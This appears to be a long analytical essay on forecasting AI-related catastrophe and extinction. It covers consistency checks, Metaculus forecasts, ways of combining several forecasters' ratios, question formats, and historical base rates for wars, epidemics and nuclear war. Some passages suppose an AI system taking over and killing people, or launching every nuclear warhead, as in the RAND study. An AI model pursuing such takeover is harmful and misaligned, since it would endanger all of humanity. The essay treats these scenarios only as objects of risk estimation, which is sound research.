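A probability that something will have happened by a certain date can't fall as the date moves later. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses this rule to test AI forecasters with questions such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts are again consistent, at 1%, 5% and 10% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 if progress is rapid.

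It is tempting to go further and apply the nesting rule to each period separately, but this is a mistake. Consider a forecaster who gives these figures:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 | Added after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 8% | 10% | 2 points |
| Extinction | 1% | 4% | 3 points |

Between 2050 and 2100, the forecaster adds more probability to extinction than to catastrophe. The figures are consistent, even though every extinction is also a catastrophe, because the catastrophe column gives the probability that at least one catastrophe has happened by each date. If an AI system takes over in 2045 and kills a fifth of humanity, that future already counts as a catastrophe in the 2050 column, so it adds nothing to the later increase. If the system kills everyone else in 2070, the extinction appears only in the 2100 column.

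*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes how such a delay could happen. Extinction might follow an AI takeover immediately, or it might come later, because a risk that had been building up materialized or because the AI system learned something new or gained a new ability.

In the table, 7% of futures have had a catastrophe by 2050 but still have survivors. Any of these could end in extinction by 2100, as could the 2% that have their first catastrophe after 2050. The probability of extinction can therefore rise by up to 9 percentage points, and the forecaster has raised it by only 3. The test for consistency is whether extinction is no more likely than catastrophe at each date. Dividing the 2-point rise in catastrophe by the 3-point rise in extinction gives a "ratio for 2050 to 2100" of 0.67, which does not show whether the forecast is consistent.

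### The Metaculus forecasts

The best-known charge of inconsistency concerns Metaculus. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (July 2025), MichaelDickens wrote that he usually adopts the site's predictions but could not for existential risk, because its forecasts seemed to contradict each other. Metaculus users gave a 0.3% chance that humans go extinct before 2100, yet the site's Ragnarök question series implied a much higher chance that the population falls by more than 95%. Dickens put that chance at 12.16% according to the community prediction, which combines users' forecasts, or 3.66% according to the Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to users with good track records.

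The commenter skmmcj replied that these are different questions. By then the community put extinction at 0.5%. It also gave a 35% chance of a catastrophe and a 10% chance that a catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity, which makes the chance of a catastrophe that severe 3.5%. The forecasts are consistent if about 14% of catastrophes that severe end in extinction (0.5 ÷ 3.5). The commenter did not hold this view but pointed out that someone could.

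The reply is correct. A fall of 95% would leave about 400 million people, more than live in the United States today. Even the figures that Dickens quoted are mathematically possible. If the probability of a near-total loss is 3.66%, about one such loss in twelve ends in extinction, and if it is 12.16%, about one in forty does. One in forty is surprising, especially for people who expect AI to be the main cause.

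The 12.16% may also be a mistake. The table in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a loss of at least 10%, for each of seven causes. Treating the causes as independent gives a total of exactly 12.16%. The table's figures for near-extinction add up to 3.66%. Dickens's two numbers therefore probably describe different events, and only the lower one refers to a 95% loss.

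Metaculus even asks the conditional question directly, which makes it possible to carry out the whole procedure. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021) concerns a fall below 400 million, and 44 forecasters put the chance of extinction at between 22% and 29% in the autumn of 2025. By that October, the community forecast on jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) had risen to 1%, and the chance of a catastrophe was 33%. The chance that a catastrophe kills at least 95% was still 10%. Multiplying the conditional figures together gives

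33% × 10% × 22% ≈ 0.7%

With 29% in place of 22%, the result is almost 1%. This is about as close to the direct forecast as anyone could expect, given that around 1,800 people answered the extinction question and only about 40 answered each conditional question.

Other forecasts on the site are still hard to reconcile. On a question written by lbiii (2024), the community gave a 2% chance that AI reduces the population to below 5,000 by 2100, twice its figure for extinction from any cause. Extinction is a slightly narrower event, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap. A single forecaster could hardly give both forecasts consistently. On Metaculus, the gap may only reflect that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer questions about AI.

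The conditional forecasts can also change a lot. In September 2024, according to a copy of Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, users gave a 65% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, and a 35% chance that AI would be the cause of a catastrophe if one happened. Together these imply at least a 23% chance that any given catastrophe would be near-total. By August 2025 the 65% had fallen to 22%, as shown beside Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018). The newer figure is much more consistent with the 10% for catastrophes in general, but a forecast that falls by two-thirds in a year was probably based on little evidence.

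Metaculus users also have little reason to try hard on these questions. Dickens repeats a complaint that some have joked about giving extinction a very low probability, since nobody will be scored if it happens. One commenter on the forum post thought this was a poor strategy, because it only helps if Metaculus still exists in 2100 and the user is alive and still cares about the points. The commenter put the chance of that at about 1 in 10,000, but such a low chance is just as much a reason not to bother being accurate.

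The difference between near-total loss and extinction may matter less to Dickens than to skmmcj, because Dickens is interested in existential catastrophe, which can leave survivors. In October 2025, 28 Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that humanity would return to 5 billion people by 3000 if it survived a fall below 400 million. By June 2026, the figure on Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* was about 61%. On these numbers, a large share of disasters that leave survivors would still do damage lasting many centuries.

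### The objection that the numbers have no basis

This arithmetic works just as well on made-up numbers, and several critics believe that p(doom) figures are made up. After Hubinger's September 2026 post, Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that "10%" from a senior researcher sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold would like researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

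*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the argument in more detail. Without similar past cases, a forecaster could still rely on a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones. Forecasters have no reliable theory of extinction caused by AI either, so they can rely only on personal judgment.

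A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge very unlikely events, because ordinary questions hardly test that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the other forecaster score better.

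A ratio could be less reliable than a single figure, because dividing one guess by another adds a second source of error. If the catastrophe figure is three times too high and the extinction figure is three times too low, the ratio is nine times too high.

The usual reply is that even guesses must be consistent. A forecaster who believes both 4% and 1 in 50 is wrong about at least one of them, and can find this out today without any data on past extinctions. This check is of some use because nobody can ever score a forecast of extinction. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that the normal way to judge a forecaster is to "set a deadline and wait", which is of little use when the prediction is that everyone will die.

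Passing the check shows that a forecaster's three answers are consistent with each other, but not that they are accurate. A forecaster who gives 10% for catastrophe, 4% for extinction and 40% for extinction given catastrophe passes. So does one who gives 90%, 36% and 40%, or 0.01%, 0.004% and 40%, even though the highest and lowest of these catastrophe probabilities differ by a factor of 9,000.

There is some evidence that consistent forecasters are also more accurate. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that tests how well people apply the rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards for accuracy, people with higher scores made better forecasts, and the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait the researchers measured. Paleka and colleagues found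 a similar pattern among AI forecasters that used models from 2024. On some tests, including the one for conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9.

Making a forecast consistent does not necessarily make it better. Paleka and colleagues also built a system that adjusted an AI model's answers until they obeyed certain rules. The adjusted forecasts did better on those rules, but not on others, and they were no more accurate. This suggests that understanding a subject makes people consistent, but that adjusting their numbers afterwards does not improve their understanding. However, *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting* cites work in which adjusting people's estimates to make them consistent did help. In the fifth step, it is therefore safest to reconsider the causes, as in the worked example, and not just change a figure until the arithmetic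 works.

All of this evidence comes from questions that resolved fairly soon. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that we can't infer anything from it about skill at forecasting extinction, and nobody has data to prove them wrong. Paleka and colleagues have released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will test the link over a few years, but not over a century or on events this rare.

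Harford also complains that an accurate number can miss the point. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. A single p(doom) has the same weakness. The ratio partly fixes this, because it gives some information about the kind of disaster, and because a forecaster whose figures fail the check has to discuss particular disasters to correct them. Gold, too, accepts that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs.

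Narayanan and Kapoor accept that use, but they object to governments acting on such numbers, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, when the people burdened by the policy could reasonably reject the guess behind it. The consistency check does not answer this objection. If one guess does not justify restricting what people may do, its agreement with two other guesses from the same person does not justify it either.

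## How to combine several forecasters' ratios and publish them

A single forecaster has one ratio, but a group has none until someone decides how to combine its members' answers. Different methods can give results that are a factor of 30 apart, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose that five people answer the two questions about AI:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
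| Eli | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Fay | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Gus | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| Hana | 2% | 0.01% | 200 |
| Ivo | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |

Eli, Gus and Ivo disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but each thinks that half of all catastrophes would end in extinction. Fay and Hana think that almost none would. Someone summarizing the group could use any of these methods:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
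| Ratio of medians | 4% ÷ 0.5% | 8 |
| Median of ratios | middle value of 2, 2, 2, 100 and 200 | 2 |
| Ratio of means | 9.4% ÷ 3.5% | 2.7 |
| Mean of ratios | 306 ÷ 5 | 61 |
| Ratio of geometric means of odds | 5.0% ÷ 0.45% | 11 |

The ratio of medians, 8, is not close to any forecaster's own ratio. It divides Gus's answer, the median for catastrophe, by Ivo's, the median for extinction. It is often the only combined ratio readers can calculate, because many survey reports give medians but not individual answers.

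The median of the ratios is 2, which is what three of the five forecasters believe. But it doesn't show that Fay and Hana disagree with the other three, and in a divided group it can change suddenly. If someone with Fay's figures replaced Gus, the median would jump from 2 to 100.

The ratio of means is easy to interpret. If you picked one of the five forecasters at random and assumed that person was right, the chance of a catastrophe would be 9.4%, the chance of extinction would be 3.5%, and about 37% of catastrophes would end in extinction. However, it gives the most weight to whoever is most worried. Eli's forecasts account for 30 of the 47 total percentage points of catastrophe and 15 of the 17.6 points of extinction. Without Eli, the ratio of means would be 6.5.

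There is no good reason to publish the mean of the ratios. It comes almost entirely from Fay and Hana, whose ratios make up 300 of the total of 306. It also depends on which probability is the numerator. A mean ratio of 61 implies that 1.6% of catastrophes end in extinction, but averaging the five forecasters' conditional probabilities (50%, 1%, 50%, 0.5% and 50%) gives 30%.

The method for combining forecasts has to be the same for both probabilities. Dividing the group's mean for catastrophe by its median for extinction gives a ratio of 19, while dividing its median for catastrophe by its mean for extinction gives 1.1. This mistake is easy to make with published tables. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, asked seven of its members about disasters that kill more than a million people in a year. For some causes it published the figure from the best model, and for others it combined the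 forecasters' odds. This is sensible when each cause is considered separately, but a ratio of two figures produced by different methods would partly reflect the difference in method.

The same people also have to answer both questions. If only Gus, Hana and Ivo answered the catastrophe question, and only Eli, Gus and Ivo answered the extinction question, both medians would be 2%. The group's ratio would be 1, even though no member has a ratio below 2.

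### Averaging probabilities or odds

The last method in the table, the geometric mean of odds, starts by converting each probability to odds, so 10% becomes 1 to 9 and 1% becomes 1 to 99. To combine five forecasts, you multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, and convert the result back into a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this logarithmic pooling and points out that it gives proper weight to experts' low probabilities, which ordinary averaging does not.

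*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for ordinary averaging. Its example is someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. The gap is small here, but it grows as the forecasts move further apart, and forecasts of extinction often differ greatly.

The best method depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. The geometric mean of odds is correct when the forecasters are all repeating the same evidence. Multiplying their odds without taking a root is correct when they started from the same view and have independent evidence. If the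 five forecasters started from even odds, multiplying would put the chance of a catastrophe at about 1 in 2.4 million, far below anyone's own estimate. People who forecast AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so multiplying would count those arguments five times.

That leaves averaging and the geometric mean of odds, and the case for averaging seems somewhat stronger. Eli, Gus and Ivo seem to have a different picture of the world from Fay and Hana, and at most one picture can be right. Real disagreements about AI risk may be similar. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, said he had found significant evidence that sceptics and worriers differ in their basic worldviews, and little sign that they had misunderstood each other. He also warned against assuming that the truth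 lies between the groups, since both could be biased in the same direction. No method of averaging can correct for a shared bias.

### Why small extinction figures make the ratio unstable

When the extinction probability is tiny, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If Hana had said 0.02% instead of 0.01%, her ratio would have been 100 instead of 200. Hardly anyone can tell a 1 in 5,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that has never happened. Adding the same 0.01 percentage points to Eli's extinction probability would leave Eli's ratio at 2.

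If Hana had put extinction at one in a billion, her ratio would be 20 million and the mean of the ratios would be 4 million. The ratio based on the geometric means of odds would rise from 11 to 112. The other three results in the table would stay the same.

Some real forecasters give answers this low. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 tournament, whose generalists were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions. Among the 88 who estimated the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Most of the 29 AI experts answered between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two gave far lower answers. The AI experts' answers for 2030 were more spread out than their answers for 2100, covering roughly ten orders of magnitude,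 so a ratio for an early deadline is likely to be less stable than one for 2100.

An extinction probability of zero makes the ratio infinite. Some people who write zero think extinction is impossible, and others have rounded down. A form that accepts only whole percentages forces more people to round. Fay, Hana and Ivo would all have to choose between 0% and 1% for extinction, and if they chose 1%, their ratios would be 10, 2 and 1. A form should accept decimals or answers such as "1 in 10,000", and a report should include the number of people who answered zero.

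The best way to present a group's ratios is to plot them all as dots on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the ratio by ten. Eli, Gus and Ivo would appear together near the left end, and Fay and Hana close together on the right. Readers would see at once that the group contains two camps, which none of the five summary figures can show. The logarithmic scale also separates Ada's ratio of 1.2 from Ben's ratio of 10, which would almost touch on an ordinary scale from 0 to 200 even though the two expect very different disasters. Anyone who answered zero for extinction can go at the right-hand edge, outside the scale.

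### How the format of the question changes the answer

Karger described an experiment that raises concerns about collecting very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute put the tournament's questions to 912 members of the public, all college graduates, recruited through the survey website Prolific. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

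The researchers then asked the same group again, using a different form. It listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction by 2100 fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the earlier answers.

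The new form changed both the way people wrote their answers and the events they could compare them with, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A follow-up suggests that the comparisons mattered. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Rodriguez and Harris report that Karger was unsure how to interpret this. These people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may only have meant that the risk is very low.

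Comparisons can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. But this was only one guess, and it could be checked against good statistics, which don't exist for extinction.

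The experiment's implications for the ratio are unclear. The public's estimates of catastrophe fell too, and if a new format lowers both probabilities by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change. But a list of very rare events could affect people's answers about extinction more than their answers about catastrophe. If the format had changed only for the extinction question, the ratio could have risen by a factor of several hundred thousand. Forecasters should therefore answer both questions in the same format, with the same comparisons or none. Experts who already have a figure in mind would probably be less affected than the public, but the institute had not tested this when Karger spoke.

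The format of the published results also matters. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". This may help explain the experiment, since someone expressing a low risk as "1 in X" may need a very large X before it feels low enough. The paper suggests using frequencies for probabilities below 1%, keeping the denominator the same, and giving figures in more than one format. Gus could write "400 in 10,000 for catastrophe and 200 in 10,000 for extinction" next to 4% and 2%.

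### What to publish with the ratio

Both probabilities have to appear next to the ratio, because very different forecasts can have the same ratio. A forecaster who gives 2% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction has a ratio of 2, and so does one who gives 80% and 40%. The second forecaster expects a catastrophe and has more reason than the first to demand drastic action.

Readers who follow only the ratio can miss a doubling of the estimated danger. In the table in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the Metaculus forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 3.06% to 6.16% between June 2022 and September 2023, and the forecast of near-extinction from AI rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. The ratio of catastrophe to near-extinction barely changed, going from 2.0 to 1.8.

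A report also needs the exact definitions, the deadline and any assumptions about policy, since changing any of these can change the ratio. It should also give the date of the forecast, because opinions about AI can change quickly.

A breakdown by cause shows whether a ratio describes one kind of disaster or a mixture, such as an AI takeover that would almost certainly kill everyone and a pandemic that almost certainly wouldn't. For a group, the breakdown should use means, because the medians for each cause may not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three people each put catastrophe at 6%, but one attributes all of it to war, one to disease and one to AI takeover. The median for each cause is zero, while the median for the total is 6%. The mean for each cause is 2%, and these add up to 6%.

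Finally, the report needs to include a separate probability for takeover or disempowerment, because a forecaster who thinks catastrophe and extinction are unlikely may still expect AI to take control and leave people alive.

The five forecasters could publish a report like this one, with invented figures throughout:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Within five years, more than 10% of the humans alive at the start die, and 10% or fewer would have died without AI |
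| Extinction | Such a catastrophe causes the population to fall below 5,000 |
| Deadline | Before January 1, 2101 |
| Date of forecast | December 1, 2026 |
| Assumptions about policy | None; each forecaster allowed for likely laws and safeguards |
| Method | Five people answered both questions together, in percentages with decimals; nobody answered zero |
| Individual answers (catastrophe, extinction) | 30%, 15%; 10%, 0.1%; 4%, 2%; 2%, 0.01%; 1%, 0.5% |
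| Individual ratios | 2, 100, 2, 200, 2 |
| Means | 9.4% and 3.5%, or 940 and 352 in 10,000; ratio 2.7 |
| Disempowerment by AI before the deadline, whether or not people die | Mean 11%; individual answers from 0.5% to 35% |

| Cause of the first catastrophe | Catastrophe (mean) | Extinction (mean) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 4.6% | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2.6% | 0.15% | 17 |
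| War | 1.8% | 0.05% | 36 |
| Other | 0.4% | 0.02% | 20 |
| Total | 9.4% | 3.52% | 2.7 |

Sorting futures by their first catastrophe avoids double counting. But if a war in 2040 kills a fifth of humanity and an AI takeover in 2070 kills everyone else, the extinction appears in the row for war. A forecaster who thinks such sequences are likely should say so in a note.

### Fuller formats

A forecaster with more time could publish a curve showing the probability of losing at least a given share of humanity. The forecast used earlier to compare thresholds gives four points on such a curve, from 12% for a loss of at least a tenth to 3% for extinction. Marcus's threshold for a catastrophe, a loss of at least 1% of humanity, would add a fifth point.

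The ratio uses only the probability that at least a tenth of humanity dies and the probability of extinction, so it doesn't show how severe the catastrophes with survivors would be. If a forecaster gives 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, the ratio is 4 and the chance of a catastrophe with survivors is 9%. Such catastrophes account for about 80 million expected deaths if they all kill 11% of humanity and about 650 million if they all kill 90%, but the ratio is the same.

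*P(Death)/Time* (Faze Point, 2026), a personal blog post, proposes something close to this curve, with a time limit for each share of deaths. It gives about a 50% chance that superintelligent AI kills at least 95% of humanity within roughly 50 years, but puts complete extinction closer to 5%, because "full, total extinction is hard to do". The post offers little support for these numbers, but it shows how steep the last part of a curve can be. A reader told only that the author's p(doom) was 50% would badly misunderstand the forecast.

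Another option is to publish a set of conditional probabilities, such as the answers to Tamay's questions on Metaculus. In August 2025, users gave an AI catastrophe a 22% chance of killing at least 95% of humanity, and a climate disaster a 1% chance. For a biological catastrophe, 166 forecasters put the chance at 7%. This format makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement, because two people can agree on how likely a pandemic is and disagree only on how many people would survive it.

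A tree of causes goes further by dividing each route to disaster into steps. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents one as a website, built by a team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp. Users enter their own probability for each route, see how much their p(doom) depends on each assumption, and compare their answers with other people's to find the most important disagreements. The team built the tree entirely from mathematical statements so that people with very different views could use it.

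Trees can also show what evidence would change a forecaster's mind. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. Nine of the 13 questions in the main comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular questions from forecasting websites. The most informative one was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. These forecasters would therefore treat a catastrophe with survivors as important evidence about extinction, which is another reason to forecast the two together.

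The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and McCaslin and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of labour it requires. They suggest shortening the interviews to one or two questions each and using language models for some of the work.

The obvious objection is that the ratio is redundant. Anyone who has a curve, a full set of conditional probabilities or a complete tree can calculate the ratio, but nobody can recover any of these from the ratio. Even the two probabilities alone contain more information than the ratio does. Journalists could also quote the ratio out of context, as they do with p(doom), repeating "a ratio of 2" without saying whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 40%.

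The ratio is short, and anyone can calculate it from the two probabilities a forecaster has already given, though it adds no information to them. Few people will build a probability tree for an interview or a social media post, but most could say "4% for catastrophe, 2% for extinction, so a ratio of 2, by 2100". The ratio also lets readers compare forecasters who use different formats, as long as their definitions match. People may quote the ratio alone, and the best protection is to put both probabilities in the same sentence.

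## How often war, disease and AI takeover would end in extinction

To judge whether a forecaster's ratio is believable, a reader needs an estimate of how likely each kind of disaster is to kill everyone else once it has killed more than 10% of humanity. A forecaster who worries about only one kind of disaster should report a ratio of 1 divided by that probability.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt searched Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. He found 17: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, or about two per century. The list probably misses some older events because earlier records are worse.

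Many of these disasters had several causes. Disease caused most of the deaths in the European colonization of the Americas, and many of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion were from drought, famine and disease. A benchmark for war therefore has to include the famines and epidemics that wars bring.

Humanity survived all 17 events, but most of them killed far less than 10% of the world's population, so they can't show directly how often a much larger disaster would end in extinction. Researchers have tried to estimate this by extrapolating.

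### Extending the curve from 10% to everyone

Large disasters are rarer than small ones, and in many datasets they become rarer in a regular way called a power law. If x is the share of humanity that dies, then

P(losing at least x) = c × x^−a

where c is a constant and a measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. To find the ratio, divide the probability of losing at least 10% by the probability of losing 100%. The constant cancels out:

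ratio = 0.1^−a ÷ 1^−a = 10^a

If a is 0.5, the ratio is about 3. If a is 1, it is 10.

Steinhardt's disasters roughly fit a = 1, so events that kill 10% should be a tenth as common as events that kill 1%. Other datasets give lower values. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses 0.41 for wars and 0.5 for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) estimates a tail parameter, 1/a, of 1.62 from 72 epidemics since 429 BC, so a is about 0.62.

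| Data | a | Ratio | Extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 wars, 1820–1997 | 0.41 | 2.6 | 39% |
| Biological and chemical terrorism | 0.5 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 72 epidemics since 429 BC | 0.62 | 4.1 | 24% |
| Steinhardt's wars, famines and epidemics | 1 | 10 | 10% |

If these ratios were right, two in five wars that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone, and a low ratio would not be evidence that a forecaster fears AI takeover. There are good reasons to think the ratios are much too low.

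Steinhardt's curve implies that a disaster kills 10% of humanity about once in 500 years. If the curve is extended to extinction, it implies that a disaster kills everybody about once in 5,000 years, so 10% losses are 10 times as common as extinction. At that rate, we would expect about 60 extinctions in the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. Our survival is weak evidence against this rate, because we could not be here to observe our own extinction, but other species don't die out that fast either. Steinhardt puts the average in the fossil record at about one extinction per species per million years. If humans died out at that rate, 10% losses would be 2,000 times as common as extinction. This comparison is crude, because some of those species only evolved into new ones and none of them faced risks like nuclear war, but the resulting ratio is still far higher than the curve's.

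The curve also extends far beyond the data. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an analysis by Vasco Grilo, covers deaths in conflicts from 1400 to 2000. Conflicts killed just under 1% of humanity in the worst year, even after Grilo adjusted the older figures upward for missing records. Five such years in a row would still fall short of the 10% threshold.

Grilo found that the result depends heavily on which years are included. A power law fitted to almost half of the years gives roughly a 0.01% chance of extinction per year, close to an earlier estimate by the researcher Stephen Clare. Fitted to the 32 worst years, it gives about 1 in 100 billion, because years become much rarer as the death toll rises above about 0.1% of humanity. Grilo prefers the lower figure. However, the worst years fall in the first half of the 17th century, mostly because of the Thirty Years' War, so the 32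 years may amount to only a few independent observations, which makes an estimate as low as 1 in 100 billion hard to support.

It is also unclear whether epidemic death tolls follow a power law. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reanalyzes Cirillo and Taleb's data and finds that a log-normal curve fits as well as a power law or better. Very large epidemics are rarer under a log-normal curve.

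Cirillo and Taleb themselves don't extend a simple power law to the whole population. No disease can kill more people than exist, so they stretch the scale before fitting the curve. Leaving out a minor term, they replace the number of deaths Y with

Z = −H × ln(1 − Y/H)

where H is the world's population. For small epidemics, Z is almost the same as Y, but it grows without limit as Y approaches H. A loss of 10% becomes 0.105H, and a loss that leaves 5,000 people out of 8 billion becomes 14.3H. The second number is 136 times the first, so the ratio is 136^0.62, or about 21. With the same epidemics and the same value of a, the ratio has gone from 4 to 21. They designed this method to estimate average death tolls, not extinction, and no data can show whether the stretched scale has the right shape near the end. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they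 apply a similar correction to 565 wars, since without one the average war would have an infinite death toll.

### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

The last survivors of a disaster are probably harder to kill than other people, but a simple power law ignores this. If the exponent a is 1, the law implies that 9,999 out of 10,000 disasters that kill at least 99.99% of humanity kill everyone. A disaster that kills 99.99% leaves 800,000 people, who are more likely than others to live on remote islands, have a rare immunity, own a large store of food, or be wherever the damage was lightest.

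In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez thinks that 100 to 1,000 survivors could be enough to repopulate the planet, if they included enough of both sexes. Leftover food and supplies would keep some survivors alive for a year to a decade, giving them time to learn to farm or fish. Between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers and already know how to grow food.

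Survivors would also live in scattered groups, and a drought or a fight that destroyed one group would usually leave the others alone. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 people, the chance is 45%, but it is much harder to believe that a group that large would have a 99% chance of dying out.

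The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that groups of survivors would live or die independently. A nuclear winter would damage harvests in many places at once, and a virus that persisted in animals could reach one group after another. Rodriguez also describes European explorers, such as the members of the Franklin Expedition in the Arctic, who starved because they did not know how to find food in places where local people lived well. But humanity would go extinct this way only if everyone failed to find food, including people who already know how to live where they are.

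Rodriguez considers extinction within about a generation "exceedingly unlikely" after a disaster that kills half of humanity but leaves infrastructure and the climate intact, "very unlikely" after a nuclear winter that leaves 800 million people alive, and still "fairly unlikely" with only 800,000 survivors. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. These estimates do not cover a second disaster that strikes the survivors, or a collapse that lasts for centuries before humanity dies out. A forecast with a deadline of 2100 would miss most of the slow collapses anyway, but it should allow for a second disaster.

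### Nuclear war

Nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave many survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation describes a study of whether an AI system could exterminate humanity if it tried. Vermeer's team assumed that the system could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, and concluded that some people would probably survive even then. Humans live in too many places for the bombs to hit them all, there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. A war between governments would probably hit fewer places, because neither side would bother to bomb uninvolved countries.

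In *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, Grilo (2022) took Metaculus users' forecasts of how likely each cause was to kill at least 10% or 95% of humanity this century. He combined them with estimates by Rodriguez and some guesses of his own about how likely the survivors would be to die out. After a loss of 10% to 95% of humanity, the estimated chance of extinction is 0.04% if infrastructure and the climate are intact and 2% if the disaster badly damages both. After a loss of more than 95%, these figures rise to 25% and 55%.

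The last two columns of this table come from dividing Grilo's figures for each cause:

| Cause | Loss of 10–95% | Loss above 95% | Extinction after a loss above 10% | Extinction, given such a loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change and geoengineering | 1.6% | 0.016% | 0.011% | 0.7% | 150 |
| Synthetic biology | 8.7% | 0.86% | 0.22% | 2.3% | 44 |
| Nuclear war | 9.2% | 0.38% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 39 |
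| Artificial intelligence | 2.4% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 29% | 3.4 |

The ratio for nuclear war should probably be higher than 39. Grilo's figures imply that 43% of nuclear wars with population losses of 95% to 100% would end in extinction. But Grilo treats all losses in that range as equally likely, so only 1 in 500 exceeds 99.99%, and Rodriguez thinks humanity would probably survive even a loss of 99.99%. If 5% of these wars ended in extinction instead, the ratio would be about 96.

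The ratio for AI is low mainly because Metaculus users thought in 2022 that three-quarters of AI catastrophes would kill more than 95% of humanity. In August 2025 they put that share at 22%, which would raise the ratio to about 11 under Grilo's other assumptions. These forecasts cover all AI catastrophes, including accidents and misuse, so they are not a benchmark for takeover alone.

### Engineered pathogens

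Apart from AI takeover, an engineered pathogen is probably the disaster most likely to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that, to cause extinction, a natural disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure. Evolution may also select against the deadliest strains, because a host who dies quickly has less time to infect others.

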